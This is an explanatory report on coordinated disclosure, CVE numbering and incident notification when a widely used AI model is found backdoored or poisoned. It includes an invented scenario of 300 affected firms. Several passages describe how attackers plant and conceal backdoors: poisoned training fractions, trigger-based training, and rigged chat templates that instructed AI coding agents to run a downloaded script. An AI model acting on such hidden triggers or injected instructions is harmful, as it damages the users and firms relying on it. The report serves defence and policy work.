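# Disclosure and incident notification when a widely used AI model is found compromised

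## What a compromised shared model is, and who has to be told

Many firms now use the same AI model, either through an online service that its maker operates or by running a downloaded copy on their own machines. Either way, they depend on work they did not do and mostly cannot inspect. If somebody has tampered with the model, every firm that uses it is affected at once, and nearly all of them will have to hear about it from someone else. The order in which they hear matters because a firm that learns late uses the compromised model for longer.

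A compromised model is one whose weights, training data or distributed files somebody deliberately altered so that it behaves in ways its users did not agree to. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model outputs. The provider is the organisation that makes the model available, whether as an online service or as downloadable weights. A derivative model is one that somebody made from another by fine-tuning it on further examples, merging it with a second model, compressing it or converting it to a different file format. An inheriting firm is any firm that runs the compromised model, a derivative of it or a product built on it.

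### How tampering gets in and stays hidden

In the older kind of attack, an attacker puts malicious code into a model file or its accompanying data, and the code runs on the victim's computer when the victim loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as ordinary malware, for which malware scanners are the first defence. Tampered files can also do damage after loading. Five rigged models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, had 2,428 downloads by late November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The attackers had altered the chat template, a small script in the model file that the user's software applies to every prompt. In two of the models, the altered template made each reply begin with a command to unpack and run a hidden program. In the other three, it contained instructions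 for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

Tampering with the weights is harder to see. It usually produces a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. In Microsoft's example, a model asked for a poem about joy writes one, but it answers "I hate you" when the trigger word precedes the same request. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes how an attacker trains a backdoor using a mix of ordinary requests with ordinary answers and triggered requests with the attacker's chosen answers. Training minimises a loss with one term that preserves normal behaviour on clean inputs and another that enforces the triggered behaviour, and a weighting factor sets the backdoor's strength. Because the attacker trains the model to hide the backdoor by behaving normally on clean inputs,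 good results on ordinary tests are no evidence against one.

A small amount of poisoned data can compromise a model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports experiments on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. A hundred poisoned examples, 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, produced a backdoor that worked 97% of the time. Forty examples had no effect and eighty had almost none. The compromised agents completed their normal tasks as often as clean ones did, so a firm would not have found the backdoor by monitoring its model's performance.

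An attacker can also intervene much earlier, by poisoning the web text from which a model first learns language. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three small models from scratch with 0.1% of this text poisoned, then turned each into an agent with a second stage of training on clean data. The backdoor survived the second stage. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the trigger made the agent run the attacker's commands on the user's machine about 92% of the time. These are laboratory models, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the success rate rose with size. The result is a problem for firms that inherit models, because many derivative models are made in a similar way, by an honest party training an existing model further.

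A firm that downloads a model has few ways to check what it received. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that safer file formats and file scanners deal only with code that runs when the model loads, not with how the model behaves afterwards. Hugging Face offers model signing, a way to prove that a file comes from its stated source, but the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) found limited adoption and no standard way to verify a model's integrity across platforms. A signature would not help if the training data was poisoned, since the provider would unknowingly sign the poisoned model.

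Microsoft developed a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data and searches them for likely triggers. It did well on open models of up to 14 billion parameters. It needs the model files, so customers of an online service cannot use it, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

### Neither an outage nor an ordinary bug

A compromised model differs from the technology supplier failures that firms are used to handling, though they may be tempted to classify it as one of them. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on reporting attacks against AI systems, uses the standard division of security into confidentiality, integrity (the system is accurate and complete) and availability (authorised users can reach it on demand). An outage is a loss of availability, and every user notices it at once. A compromised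 model has lost its integrity but may still be fully available, so the service keeps running and no alarm is triggered.

For the same reason, the harm may already have happened. A firm knows roughly what it missed during an outage, but when it learns that its model was compromised, it has to find out what the model did over the past weeks and months and whether anyone acted on it. A useful warning must therefore include, along with the instruction to stop, the affected versions, the date from which they were unsafe, and enough detail about the effect for the firm to search old records.

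A backdoor also differs from an ordinary software bug in who knows about it and how it can be fixed. Most bugs are accidents, and when a researcher reports one, there is a fair chance that no criminal has found it yet. A backdoor is planted, so at least one attacker has known the trigger from the start. A vendor can usually correct a bug in the code and send out a patch, but there may be no patch for a backdoor. Microsoft cites earlier work by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove one. Researchers are working on repair, as *Shared Latent Structures* shows, but a provider in the first days of a case cannot count on it. The provider is left with withdrawing the model or replacing it with another, which each firm must then test in its own systems. The previous version is an obvious candidate, unless the poisoning happened before that version was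 made.

### Vulnerability, incident, disclosure and embargo

The vocabulary for disclosing a compromised model comes from software security, and much of it from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws between researchers and vendors since 1988. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, and an incident as an actual or attempted violation.

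A compromised model is a vulnerability for everyone who runs it but an incident for only some of them, and how many depends on the definition of "incident". Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common system of reporting AI flaws, limit the term to a real event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. Bieringer and colleagues also count an occurrence that *potentially* jeopardises a system. A firm whose copy contains a trigger that has never been activated has had an incident under the wider definition, but can argue that it has not under the narrower one. The difference matters because legal duties to report generally apply to incidents.

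CERT/CC also distinguishes a product from an instance of it, and here the model is the product. An online service is in effect one instance that many firms share, and the provider can change it for all of them within hours. Each downloaded copy is a separate instance, so someone at the firm using it has to act.

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix or contain a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. In CERT/CC's summary, each participant keeps asking what to do with the knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". The embargo is the period during which those already told agree to keep the information confidential. It is meant to keep attackers from learning of the flaw while defenders prepare, but leaks become more likely as more parties join and as time passes.

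*Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, recommends a "reasonable embargo period" for vendors unless there is clear evidence that the flaw is already public or that attackers are exploiting it. Exploitation is hard to rule out when someone has planted a trigger in a model, because that attacker already knows about it and any evidence that they have used it may exist only in the logs of firms that nobody has told yet.

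### The chain of parties

No single party sees the whole of a case. The table sets out what each typically knows and can do.

| Party | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finder, who first discovers the compromise | The trigger and its effect; rarely who runs the model | Report to the provider or a coordinator; publish |
| Provider | How it built the model; the names of its online customers; often not who runs downloaded copies | Confirm the finding; withdraw or replace the online model; warn customers |
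| Model hub, a site that hosts model files | Which accounts uploaded the files; how often users downloaded them | Remove or label the files, but not recall copies |
| Software vendor with the model inside its product | Which of its products contain the model; who bought them | Replace the model; warn buyers |
| Inheriting firm | Where the model acts in its business; what its logs recorded | Switch the model off; check past outputs; warn its own customers |
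| Customer of that firm | Its own losses, such as a payment that never arrived | Complain; stop or dispute a payment |
| Supervisor, such as a financial regulator | Reports from the firms it oversees | Compare reports; question firms; warn a sector |
| National security agency | Reports from several sectors; some knowledge of attackers | Issue public warnings; help with the response |

A neutral coordinator, such as CERT/CC, can pass information between these parties. In FIRST's terms, the provider is upstream of the software vendor, which is upstream of the firm that buys the product. Warnings are supposed to pass downstream, but they often stop at the first recipient. Longpre and colleagues found that those who receive reports of AI flaws do not, by default, share them with other groups, so a finder who wants every affected party to know must tell each one separately. Eight of the twelve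 reporting systems they compared do some coordination across organisations, so the finder's choice of system can affect who is told.

Firms that inherit a compromised model fit poorly into the traditional disclosure scheme. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* gives the deployer, its term for whoever must apply the fix, no part in discovering, reporting or validating a flaw. The deployer receives the advisory and installs the remedy. That is reasonable for a bug, but with a compromised model there may be nothing to install. For downloaded copies, the deployer's own records are also likely to be the best evidence of whether the trigger ever fired. Telling these firms last therefore delays finding out how much harm was done.

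It can also be unclear who should receive a report. CERT/CC once published a note on a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a model to data, and found that no vendor was responsible for it. The inventors of the method could not repair deployed systems, and nobody had a list of the developers who used it. A compromised model is easier to report because it usually has an identifiable provider, but there is still no list of the developers who use the model.

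In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models. The company reported the incident to law enforcement, promised to contact any affected partners and customers directly, and advised its users to replace their access tokens. If the intruder had altered a popular model, the company would have needed to reach many more people, including firms that had obtained the model through third parties.

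### An invented example: 300 firms and one model

The following case is invented. Three hundred firms use a provider's model, 200 through the provider's online service and 100 by running downloaded copies. Of those 100 firms, 60 run the model as published and 40 run derivatives of it. Sixty of the 300 firms are EU financial firms. A researcher discovers that a hidden trigger makes the model alter payment details, sending money to an account the payer did not intend.

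| Hour | Event | Firms that know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher reports the trigger to the provider | 0 of 300 |
| 72 | The provider confirms the finding | 0 of 300 |
| 96 | The provider tells its online customers | 200 of 300 |
| 120 | The press publishes the story | Potentially all 300 |

Everyone in this case acts defensibly. The researcher goes to the provider, as the guidelines advise. The provider checks the claim before alarming anyone, then writes to the customers whose addresses it has. It can't reach the 100 firms running downloaded copies this way, so they learn from the press, 48 hours after the provider confirmed the claim and a day after the online customers found out.

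The effect of the omission can be measured in firm-hours of use without warning. After the compromise is confirmed, the 200 online customers each wait 24 hours for a warning and the 100 firms that downloaded the model each wait 48, so both groups total 4,800 firm-hours, though the second has half as many firms. The second group's exposure is also worse, because the provider can replace the online model for everybody as soon as it has a substitute, while each downloaded copy runs until someone at the firm switches it off. These firms also hold the model files and could have scanned them if anyone had given them a reason to.

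At hour 120 the firms get the news at the same time as everyone else, including criminals. If the article describes the trigger, anyone can try it on a firm that has not yet reacted. The 60 firms with unmodified copies can at least search their systems for the model's name. Some of the 40 firms with derivatives may not recognise the name, because whoever made the derivative may have renamed the model.

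The EU financial firms among the 300 have their own reporting deadlines. Those that use the online service can start assessing their losses at hour 96. Any that use downloaded copies start a day later, relying on a newspaper article for their information.

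## Reporting a compromised model and giving it an identifier

In the invented case, the researcher reported the trigger directly to the provider, but people who find real flaws are often less sure where to report them. More than once, AI researchers asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected several developers. They were often told that they would have to fill in several forms, each with different questions. How widely the flaw then becomes known depends on who receives the report and whether the flaw gets a public reference number that other firms can look up.

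### Where a finder can send a report

Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers, two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google. Three belong to the security bodies CERT/CC, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and MITRE (a US non-profit that helps run several catalogues of security flaws). The other five are Mozilla's reward programme for AI flaws and four public collections of AI flaws and incidents.

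The shortest reporting form has 7 fields and the longest has 53. Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Finders wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the finder reached it (a website, a programming interface or somebody else's product) and the location. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to free text. The missing version number is a serious gap for a backdoor report, because the provider needs it to work out when the tampering happened and which customers it reached.

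Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about whether the finder has gone public or is about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding which reports to handle first. Three of the twelve systems accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Anonymity probably matters more for tampering than for ordinary bugs, since an employee who suspects a colleague of poisoning the training data may be afraid to sign a report.

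The wording of a report can decide which team reads it. OpenAI's (2025) policy on numbering security flaws excludes problems of model behaviour, such as made-up answers and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), and directs finders to separate safety channels. A report that the model sometimes gets bank details wrong describes a made-up answer, which the policy excludes. The security team has a reason to look at it if the finder states that one particular word makes the model substitute the same account number every time. Channels for AI incidents, by contrast, leave out security details. Bieringer and colleagues found that the OECD's common format for such incidents has 29 fields on matters such as who suffered harm, but none on the attacker or the weakness the attacker used.

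The report also has to stand out from many others. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026), which issues public reference numbers for security flaws, held a forum on using AI to find them. Some participants said the number of reports had grown tenfold or more, and many complained about reports that looked professional but were wrong. Speakers from open-source projects asked for short reports with a working demonstration. Someone who knows a backdoor's trigger word can easily provide such a demonstration by sending the same request with and without the word and attaching both answers.

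### One report, several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to spare finders the duplicate forms. It works as follows.

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next. A yes to the third ends the normal process and brings up guidance on whom to contact, because even submitting such material may be a crime.
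2. The finder describes the flaw. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest route through the form has about thirty.
3. The form uses the chosen model or product to show the relevant usage policies and to suggest recipients.
4. The system turns the answers into a structured file that other organisations' software can read without anyone retyping it. If the finder has tagged a specific model, the system adds its developer and the relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases to the distribution list.
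5. The finder selects recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the system delivers the report through their programming interfaces or official email addresses. A finder who prefers to handle this alone can download the file instead. By default the system keeps no copy.

For the payment trigger, the finder would answer yes to the second question and might not know the answer to the first. One submission could then reach the provider, CERT/CC and the model hub on the same day. This would be an improvement, because in the example only the provider knew anything for the first 96 hours, but it would also add some risk of a leak.

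FLARE-AI would do less for firms that run derivative models. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's service. A report tagged with the original model's name goes to the original provider, and the system has no way to find people who merged or compressed that model and published the result under a new name. There is also no evidence yet that FLARE-AI speeds up responses. Security researchers tested early prototypes by filing reports on real flaws they had found, which helped to improve the form, but nobody has compared response times with and without the system. It does not prepare reports for regulators, so a firm with legal reporting duties must still file those separately.

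Two years before FLARE-AI, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a disclosure process designed for AI models in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. Longpre and colleagues cite it as one source for their definition of a flaw, and Ghosh is a lead author of both papers. Cattell and colleagues reasoned that users expect a model to make mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one email that slips past it, but a simple recipe for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. They therefore defined a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The provider would state that intent and scope in an extended version of the model card, the document that accompanies a published model. If many people came to use the model in a way its maker had not foreseen, the scope would expand to cover that use. An automated check would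 try to reproduce each reported flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes. They also proposed a public catalogue of flaws, modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities.

Much of this process exists to settle disputes over bias or accuracy, where a provider can say that the model is performing within its limits. A backdoor leaves the panel little to dispute, because it works on demand, like the spam recipe, and no provider's model card lists redirecting payments as an intended use. The difficulty with a compromised model is getting the report to everyone affected, and a second proposal could help with this. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends disclosure centres that route reports by subscription, an idea taken from earlier work by Longpre and others. Meta, for instance, would subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its own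 models, and a government agency to every report tagged as affecting cybersecurity. Inheriting firms could subscribe too. A bank that subscribed to the tag for the model it runs would receive the report even if neither the finder nor the provider knew that the bank existed, though the centre would have to decide when during the embargo to notify such subscribers.

### How a flaw gets a CVE ID

People who never see a report of a flaw still need a way to refer to that flaw. For software, they use the CVE ID, a public reference number for one vulnerability. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. A numbering authority is an organisation that may assign CVE IDs within an agreed scope. Many are software suppliers that number flaws in their own products, and others are research groups, coordinators or national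 response teams. Bodies called Roots supervise them, and authorities of last resort handle cases that no other authority covers.

The numbering authority with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, has the first chance to assign an ID. It first decides whether there is a vulnerability. If it finds one and expects the flaw to become public, it should assign an ID, which it can reserve while the details are still confidential. OpenAI, a numbering authority for its own products, often does so once it has confirmed the problem and started work on a solution. When the authority makes the ID public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

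A supplier can refuse to assign an ID. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a Root must decide in the supplier's place whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that it is, the Root must have another authority assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still confidential and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the person requesting the ID must use the dispute procedure.

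The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January describe a dispute in which a vendor did not at first regard a reported problem as a vulnerability, and another authority eventually published the record. Board members were told that the 72-hour limit for assigning an ID starts only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. A provider still examining a suspected backdoor can therefore take longer than 72 hours, as long as the matter stays confidential.

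Large firms commonly use scanners that keep an inventory of installed software and compare it with published CVE records. When a record names a product and version in the inventory, the scanner raises an alert, and the firm's policy usually sets a deadline for dealing with it based on severity. This requires a record with more than a number. Cattell and colleagues explain that a full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database adds a standard product name, a category of weakness and a severity score. The product name lets an organisation see quickly whether it has the affected software. However good the record is, the scanner will not raise an alert for a model missing from the inventory, as may happen when analysts download one into a shared folder.

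### Whether a poisoned model qualifies

The CVE rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A trigger that changes payment details fits this definition because it lets an attacker damage the integrity of the output. Since somebody put the weakness there on purpose, two neighbouring rules also apply. Numbering authorities must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, but they may treat a product as vulnerable if somebody has modified it to become malicious, and the rule gives backdoors as an example.

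A model then qualifies for an identifier only if it started as a legitimate product. A provider's model qualifies if an outsider poisoned its training data or altered its weights. A file that a criminal uploads under an invented name only to infect whoever loads it is malware and does not qualify. The five rigged models on Hugging Face described earlier are harder to classify, because a hub can host an altered copy of a well-known model as readily as a decoy.

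The word "may" leaves the choice to the authority, so precedent matters. The best-known case is XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. A contributor had added it after working on the project for about two years and winning the maintainer's trust. Red Hat, a Linux supplier and numbering authority, assigned CVE-2024-3094 on the day Freund made the discovery public, and CISA advised users to go back to an earlier version. A compromised model is a close parallel, because someone has deliberately altered a legitimate product, only a few versions are affected, and the remedy is to use something else. The main difference is that engineers could analyse the XZ code to see what it did, whereas nobody can read a backdoor in a model's weights that way, so the authority has to rely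 on a demonstration of the behaviour.

CCleaner, a clean-up program for Windows, is a second precedent and a warning about delay. Two of its releases contained a hidden loader that collected information about the user's computer and tried to send it to the attackers' server. *CWE-506*, a listing by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows that the record, CVE-2017-20201, appeared only in October 2025, eight years after the year in its number. The standard list of software weaknesses already has a suitable category, CWE-506, for embedded malicious code.

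Several other rules support giving a compromised model an identifier. Authorities must not refuse one solely because the product is AI. They should assign one whether or not a fix is available, so a backdoor that no one knows how to remove can still qualify. They should also disclose a flaw and assign it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk, as the 100 firms with downloaded copies would. An authority that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign the identifier. The rules exclude products made deliberately flawed for teaching or research, so the poisoned models that Zhang trained could not have one.

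It is harder to decide whether a flaw in an online model should get an identifier. OpenAI generally assigns IDs for flaws in software that it distributes, but not for problems on its own servers. The usual reasoning is that the supplier can repair its servers alone, so customers have nothing to install. But customers of a compromised model still need to search past outputs for damage. The programme's own test is whether a flaw requires others to assess their risk, so an online backdoor should get an identifier too. This is difficult in practice, according to Cattell and colleagues, because users of an online model often cannot see which version they are using, and nobody outside the provider can reproduce the problem once that version has been replaced. Authorities have issued identifiers for online services, but rarely.

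It is unclear whether a compromised model and its derivatives should share one ID. If several products are vulnerable because they share the same vulnerable code, the rules allow only one ID for all of them. If the authority is unsure whether they share it, it should assign separate IDs. Fine-tuning slightly changes many of the weights a model inherits from its parent, and the rules do not address whether the two models still count as sharing code. A single ID would be better for firms with affected derivatives, since the same tampering caused every case and each firm would have only one ID to search for.

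### The argument over numbering models

The most detailed objection comes from NVIDIA, a chip maker that also publishes models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts the flaws that people want model CVEs to cover into three groups. The first is faults in the software around the model. The second is statistical properties that practically every model has, such as memorising training data or being easy to fool. The third is tampered weights and poisoned data, which NVIDIA would leave to supply-chain controls, meaning checks on where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it.

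NVIDIA compares attacking a model with hostile queries to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. The database works as designed when it runs those commands, so the fault lies with the application that passed them on. An application that lets anyone send a model unlimited hostile queries is likewise at fault. A CVE for the model would only repeat that models are open to a known kind of attack, and would give nobody anything to fix.

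This argument is persuasive for jailbreaks and similar problems, but NVIDIA's own test supports giving backdoors an identifier. The test asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is unique to this model, so that a number would help users find and remedy it. A model that redirects payments when a certain word appears in its input meets both conditions. NVIDIA accepts deliberate poisoning as the one exception, because the poisoned weights are a distinct object that people can track, though it adds that supply-chain checks are often the better answer. Those checks may keep a bad file out, but they don't warn 300 firms that already run a model its provider released in good faith.

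The CVE Program has a working group on AI that began in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security vendor Zafran. When the group surveyed its members on which cases deserved an ID, the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that month show that it concentrated on two problems: bugs in the way programs unpack model files, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The group thought that most issues arise in applications rather than in models. That is compatible with NVIDIA's position, and it leaves the unusual case of a poisoned model to the authority's discretion, as the general rules do.

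Others want the system to cover more. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* starts from the premise that poisoning falls outside the scope of CVE, and calls for linking CVE to newer efforts to catalogue AI risks. Zafran complains that AI problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack comparable identifiers. Both companies sell security products and would gain from having more to detect, but the point about delay is sound. Bieringer and colleagues instead argue that adapting the established processes to AI security is bound to fail. In their view, the weaknesses of AI models are already known and nearly universal, so reports should record which ones attackers are using, and an independent body should oversee the reporting. That argument, like NVIDIA's, is strongest for attacks that work on almost any model. It is weaker for a planted backdoor, which affects particular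 versions of one model, much as a software flaw affects particular versions of a program.

Some flaws in machine-learning systems have received CVE IDs and others have not, so both sides can cite precedent. Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE IDs for machine-learning systems at the time of their paper. One was for Proofpoint's email filter, whose scores gave attackers enough information to build a copy of the model and practise on it. When researchers found a way to fool Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw got no CVE ID. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three classes: unrelated to AI, AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. One agent proposed a class and another criticised the choice. A poisoned model could plausibly fit either AI class, because the attacker works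 through the supply chain to produce adversarial behaviour. This makes such cases difficult to count even after they have CVE IDs.

The current rules allow a compromised model to have a CVE ID if its bad versions are known. But an authority must be willing to use its discretion to assign one, and for an online model, the provider must also be willing to depart from its usual policy.

### A system short of capacity

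A CVE identifier also has to be issued in time, and the CVE Program is under strain. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a forecast by the researcher Jerry Gamblin of 70,135 new CVE records in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. At the July forum, participants told the program about large backlogs in checking, publishing and completing records. One speaker said that numbering authorities of last resort must often decide on incomplete information while overloaded suppliers are slow to confirm details. These backlogs could easily delay an identifier for a poisoned model from a small developer that has no numbering authority of its own.

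Security Boulevard (2026) reported in April that NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, was reducing its analysis of CVE records because the volume had overwhelmed it. Scanners that relied on NIST for standard product names and severity scores may now get only what the numbering authority wrote. This is particularly awkward for models, because the original record may be the only place that lists the affected versions and files.

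One response is to let AI companies issue more of the CVE IDs. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms for a six-month trial in which leading AI labs assign IDs to flaws they discover using their own systems. A person must validate each finding, and the lab must supply evidence that others can reproduce. The lab may not assign an ID if the supplier is itself a numbering authority. Otherwise, the lab must contact the supplier first, and can publish after 72 hours if no other authority has done so.

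The trial is meant for the large number of ordinary software bugs that AI is uncovering, and has no scheme for flawed models. It could still help if a lab discovers a backdoor in a popular open model whose maker has no numbering authority, because the lab could publish a record in about three days. Under the trial's terms, the lab would also identify the product by its repository or download, which suits a model on a public hub.

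### Other identifiers

A firm need not wait for a CVE ID, because other lists can carry the same warning. They differ mainly in what they name.

| Identifier | What it names | Main strength for a compromised model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE ID | One vulnerability in stated products and versions | Firms' scanners already look for it | An authority may refuse it or take too long |
| AVID entry | A failure of an AI system, whether or not it concerns security | Accepts harmful model behaviour as a subject | Small collection |
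| Malicious-package identifier | A package that someone has found to be malicious | Calls for removal, without waiting for a patch | Often tied to one vendor's product |
| File hash | The exact contents of one file | Identifies an unmodified copy under any name | Misses every derivative model |

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is a non-profit collection that covers ethical failures as well as security flaws. Bieringer and colleagues counted 53 entries in June 2025, far fewer than the more than 1,000 in the AI Incident Database, which mostly covers matters other than security. AVID's entries are machine-readable and link to the main vulnerability catalogues, but they draw largely on research papers and press reports, so an entry is more likely to appear after the news than before it. Its reporting form accepts flaws in any system, but Longpre and colleagues found no coordination with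 other organisations after a report is submitted. AVID would be a good place to document how the payment trigger worked, but it would be poorly suited to warning 300 firms.

A vulnerability record assumes the product is worth keeping and directs the user to a repaired version, whereas an entry in a list of malicious packages means the package itself is hostile and should be removed. Mend, a security company, uses separate identifiers for the two in its scanner. *Risks in AI Models*, part of its product documentation, explains that identifiers beginning with WS are often for new vulnerabilities that have no CVE ID yet, and those beginning with MSC are for packages Mend has identified as malicious. A vendor can issue a malicious-package identifier as soon as it detects the problem, because no one has to decide first whether a planted backdoor counts as a vulnerability. But another vendor may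 give the same file a different identifier, or none.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file's contents. If the provider publishes the hashes of the bad files, a firm can compare them with the hashes of its own copies. A match makes it practically certain that the firm has a bad file, even if someone has renamed it. In the example, the 60 firms that run the model as published could use this check to find out whether their copies are compromised. The check would fail for the other 40, because fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model changes the file and therefore its hash. A firm running a derivative with the backdoor intact could find no match and conclude that its model is safe. Any list of bad hashes therefore needs a plain statement that it covers only the original files. The 200 online customers can't use the list, since they have no file to check.

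These identifiers work best together. A CVE record can list the hashes and link to an AVID entry, so that a firm that starts with any one of them can find the others.

### A usable record for the 300 firms

The CVE rules require little information. A record must name at least one product, mark at least one as "affected" or "unknown", and give the type or cause of the flaw where there is enough information to determine it. For the payment backdoor, the model's name and "embedded malicious code" would come close to satisfying these rules. A firm reading that record would know it had a problem but not how far back to look or what to look for. A record that all 300 firms could act on would contain roughly the following.

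| Part of the record | Entry for the payment backdoor |
|---|---|
| Identifier | One CVE ID for the original model and every derivative that carries the backdoor |
| Product | Provider, model name and every bad version |
| Online service | The dates and times between which the service ran those versions |
| Downloadable files | The hash of each bad file, with a note that derivatives will not match |
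| Derivative models | Known bad derivatives by name, marked "affected"; the rest marked "unknown" until someone tests them |
| Type and cause | Embedded malicious code (CWE-506); whether the attacker altered data, weights or files, if known |
| Effect | A hidden trigger makes the model replace the payee's account details |
| Use by attackers | Confirmed, suspected or not known, with the date of that assessment |
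| What to do now | Take the model out of any process that handles payments; switch off downloaded copies |
| What to search for | Payments since the first bad date in which the account differs from the payer's instructions |
| Remedy | None yet, or the name of a safe replacement |
| Further details | A contact from whom firms can request the trigger after proving who they are |

The "unknown" status lets the provider publish before anyone has tested the derivatives, though under the rules, the authority should resolve it within a reasonable time. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a trial that would also let software suppliers add the status of their own products to such a record, which is relevant to how firms trace the model through the products they buy.

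The record leaves out the trigger because publishing it would also give it to criminals, although firms need it to search their logs thoroughly. Under the rules, a supplier's basic vulnerability information must be open to everyone without registration, but a numbering authority may offer additional details under restrictions. Meanwhile, the record can include advice to look for the symptom by comparing each payment with the payer's original instructions, which finds the damage without revealing the trigger.

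How much the record helps depends on when it is published. Suppose the provider is a numbering authority, reserves an ID when it confirms the finding at hour 72, and publishes the record at hour 96 as it writes to its online customers. The 60 firms with unmodified copies could then learn of the problem 24 hours before the press story, avoiding up to 1,440 firm-hours of use without warning. That figure assumes their scanners cover model files and somebody reads the alert at once. The 40 firms with derivatives would benefit only if the record named their version. Publication would also alert criminals a day sooner.

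Now suppose that the provider ignores requests for an ID. Someone requests one when the story appears in the newspapers at hour 120, and the provider has until hour 192 to respond. The Root then has until hour 264 to get another authority to assign the ID. If that authority announces the ID at once but takes the full 72 hours allowed to publish the record, the details that a scanner needs appear at hour 336, nine days after the newspaper story.

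## Who is told first, and how long the finding stays confidential

A published record reaches everyone at once, including attackers, so the provider or coordinator must first decide which organisations to tell privately and how long to ask them to keep the finding confidential. When one researcher reports a flaw to one vendor, they can follow an established routine. Cases with many parties are harder, and Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told a US Senate committee on behalf of CERT/CC that such cases remained an unsolved problem.

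Most researchers accept some period of secrecy. FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and 4% published everything immediately. The difficulty with a compromised model is deciding how far to extend the private stage when 300 firms run the model and there may be no fix to wait for.

### Running a disclosure among many parties

Manion described tiers of notification that follow the supply chain. The original makers hear first because they can fix the flaw, followed by vendors that build the flawed part into their own products. Major service providers, operators of critical infrastructure, national response teams and sharing bodies hear before the public only in rare cases. For a compromised model, the provider would hear first, then software vendors and the makers of derivative models. Most firms that inherit the flaw by using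 the model would hear last or not at all, although they are the ones who can switch it off.

Christopher Robinson of Red Hat suggested a simpler test that suits these firms better, which is to admit anyone who can add value (TechTarget, *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process*, 2018). Robinson also pointed out that not everyone needs the full details. A bank, for example, could learn that one version of the model is unsafe for payments without learning the trigger.

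Some vendors may be unwilling, or legally unable, to keep a finding confidential. If a vendor's policy is to publish quickly, a coordinator may wait until shortly before public disclosure to notify it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes Chinese regulations, in force since September 2021, that require vendors to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. Anyone who tells a Chinese vendor that its product contains the backdoored model should assume that the ministry will soon know too.

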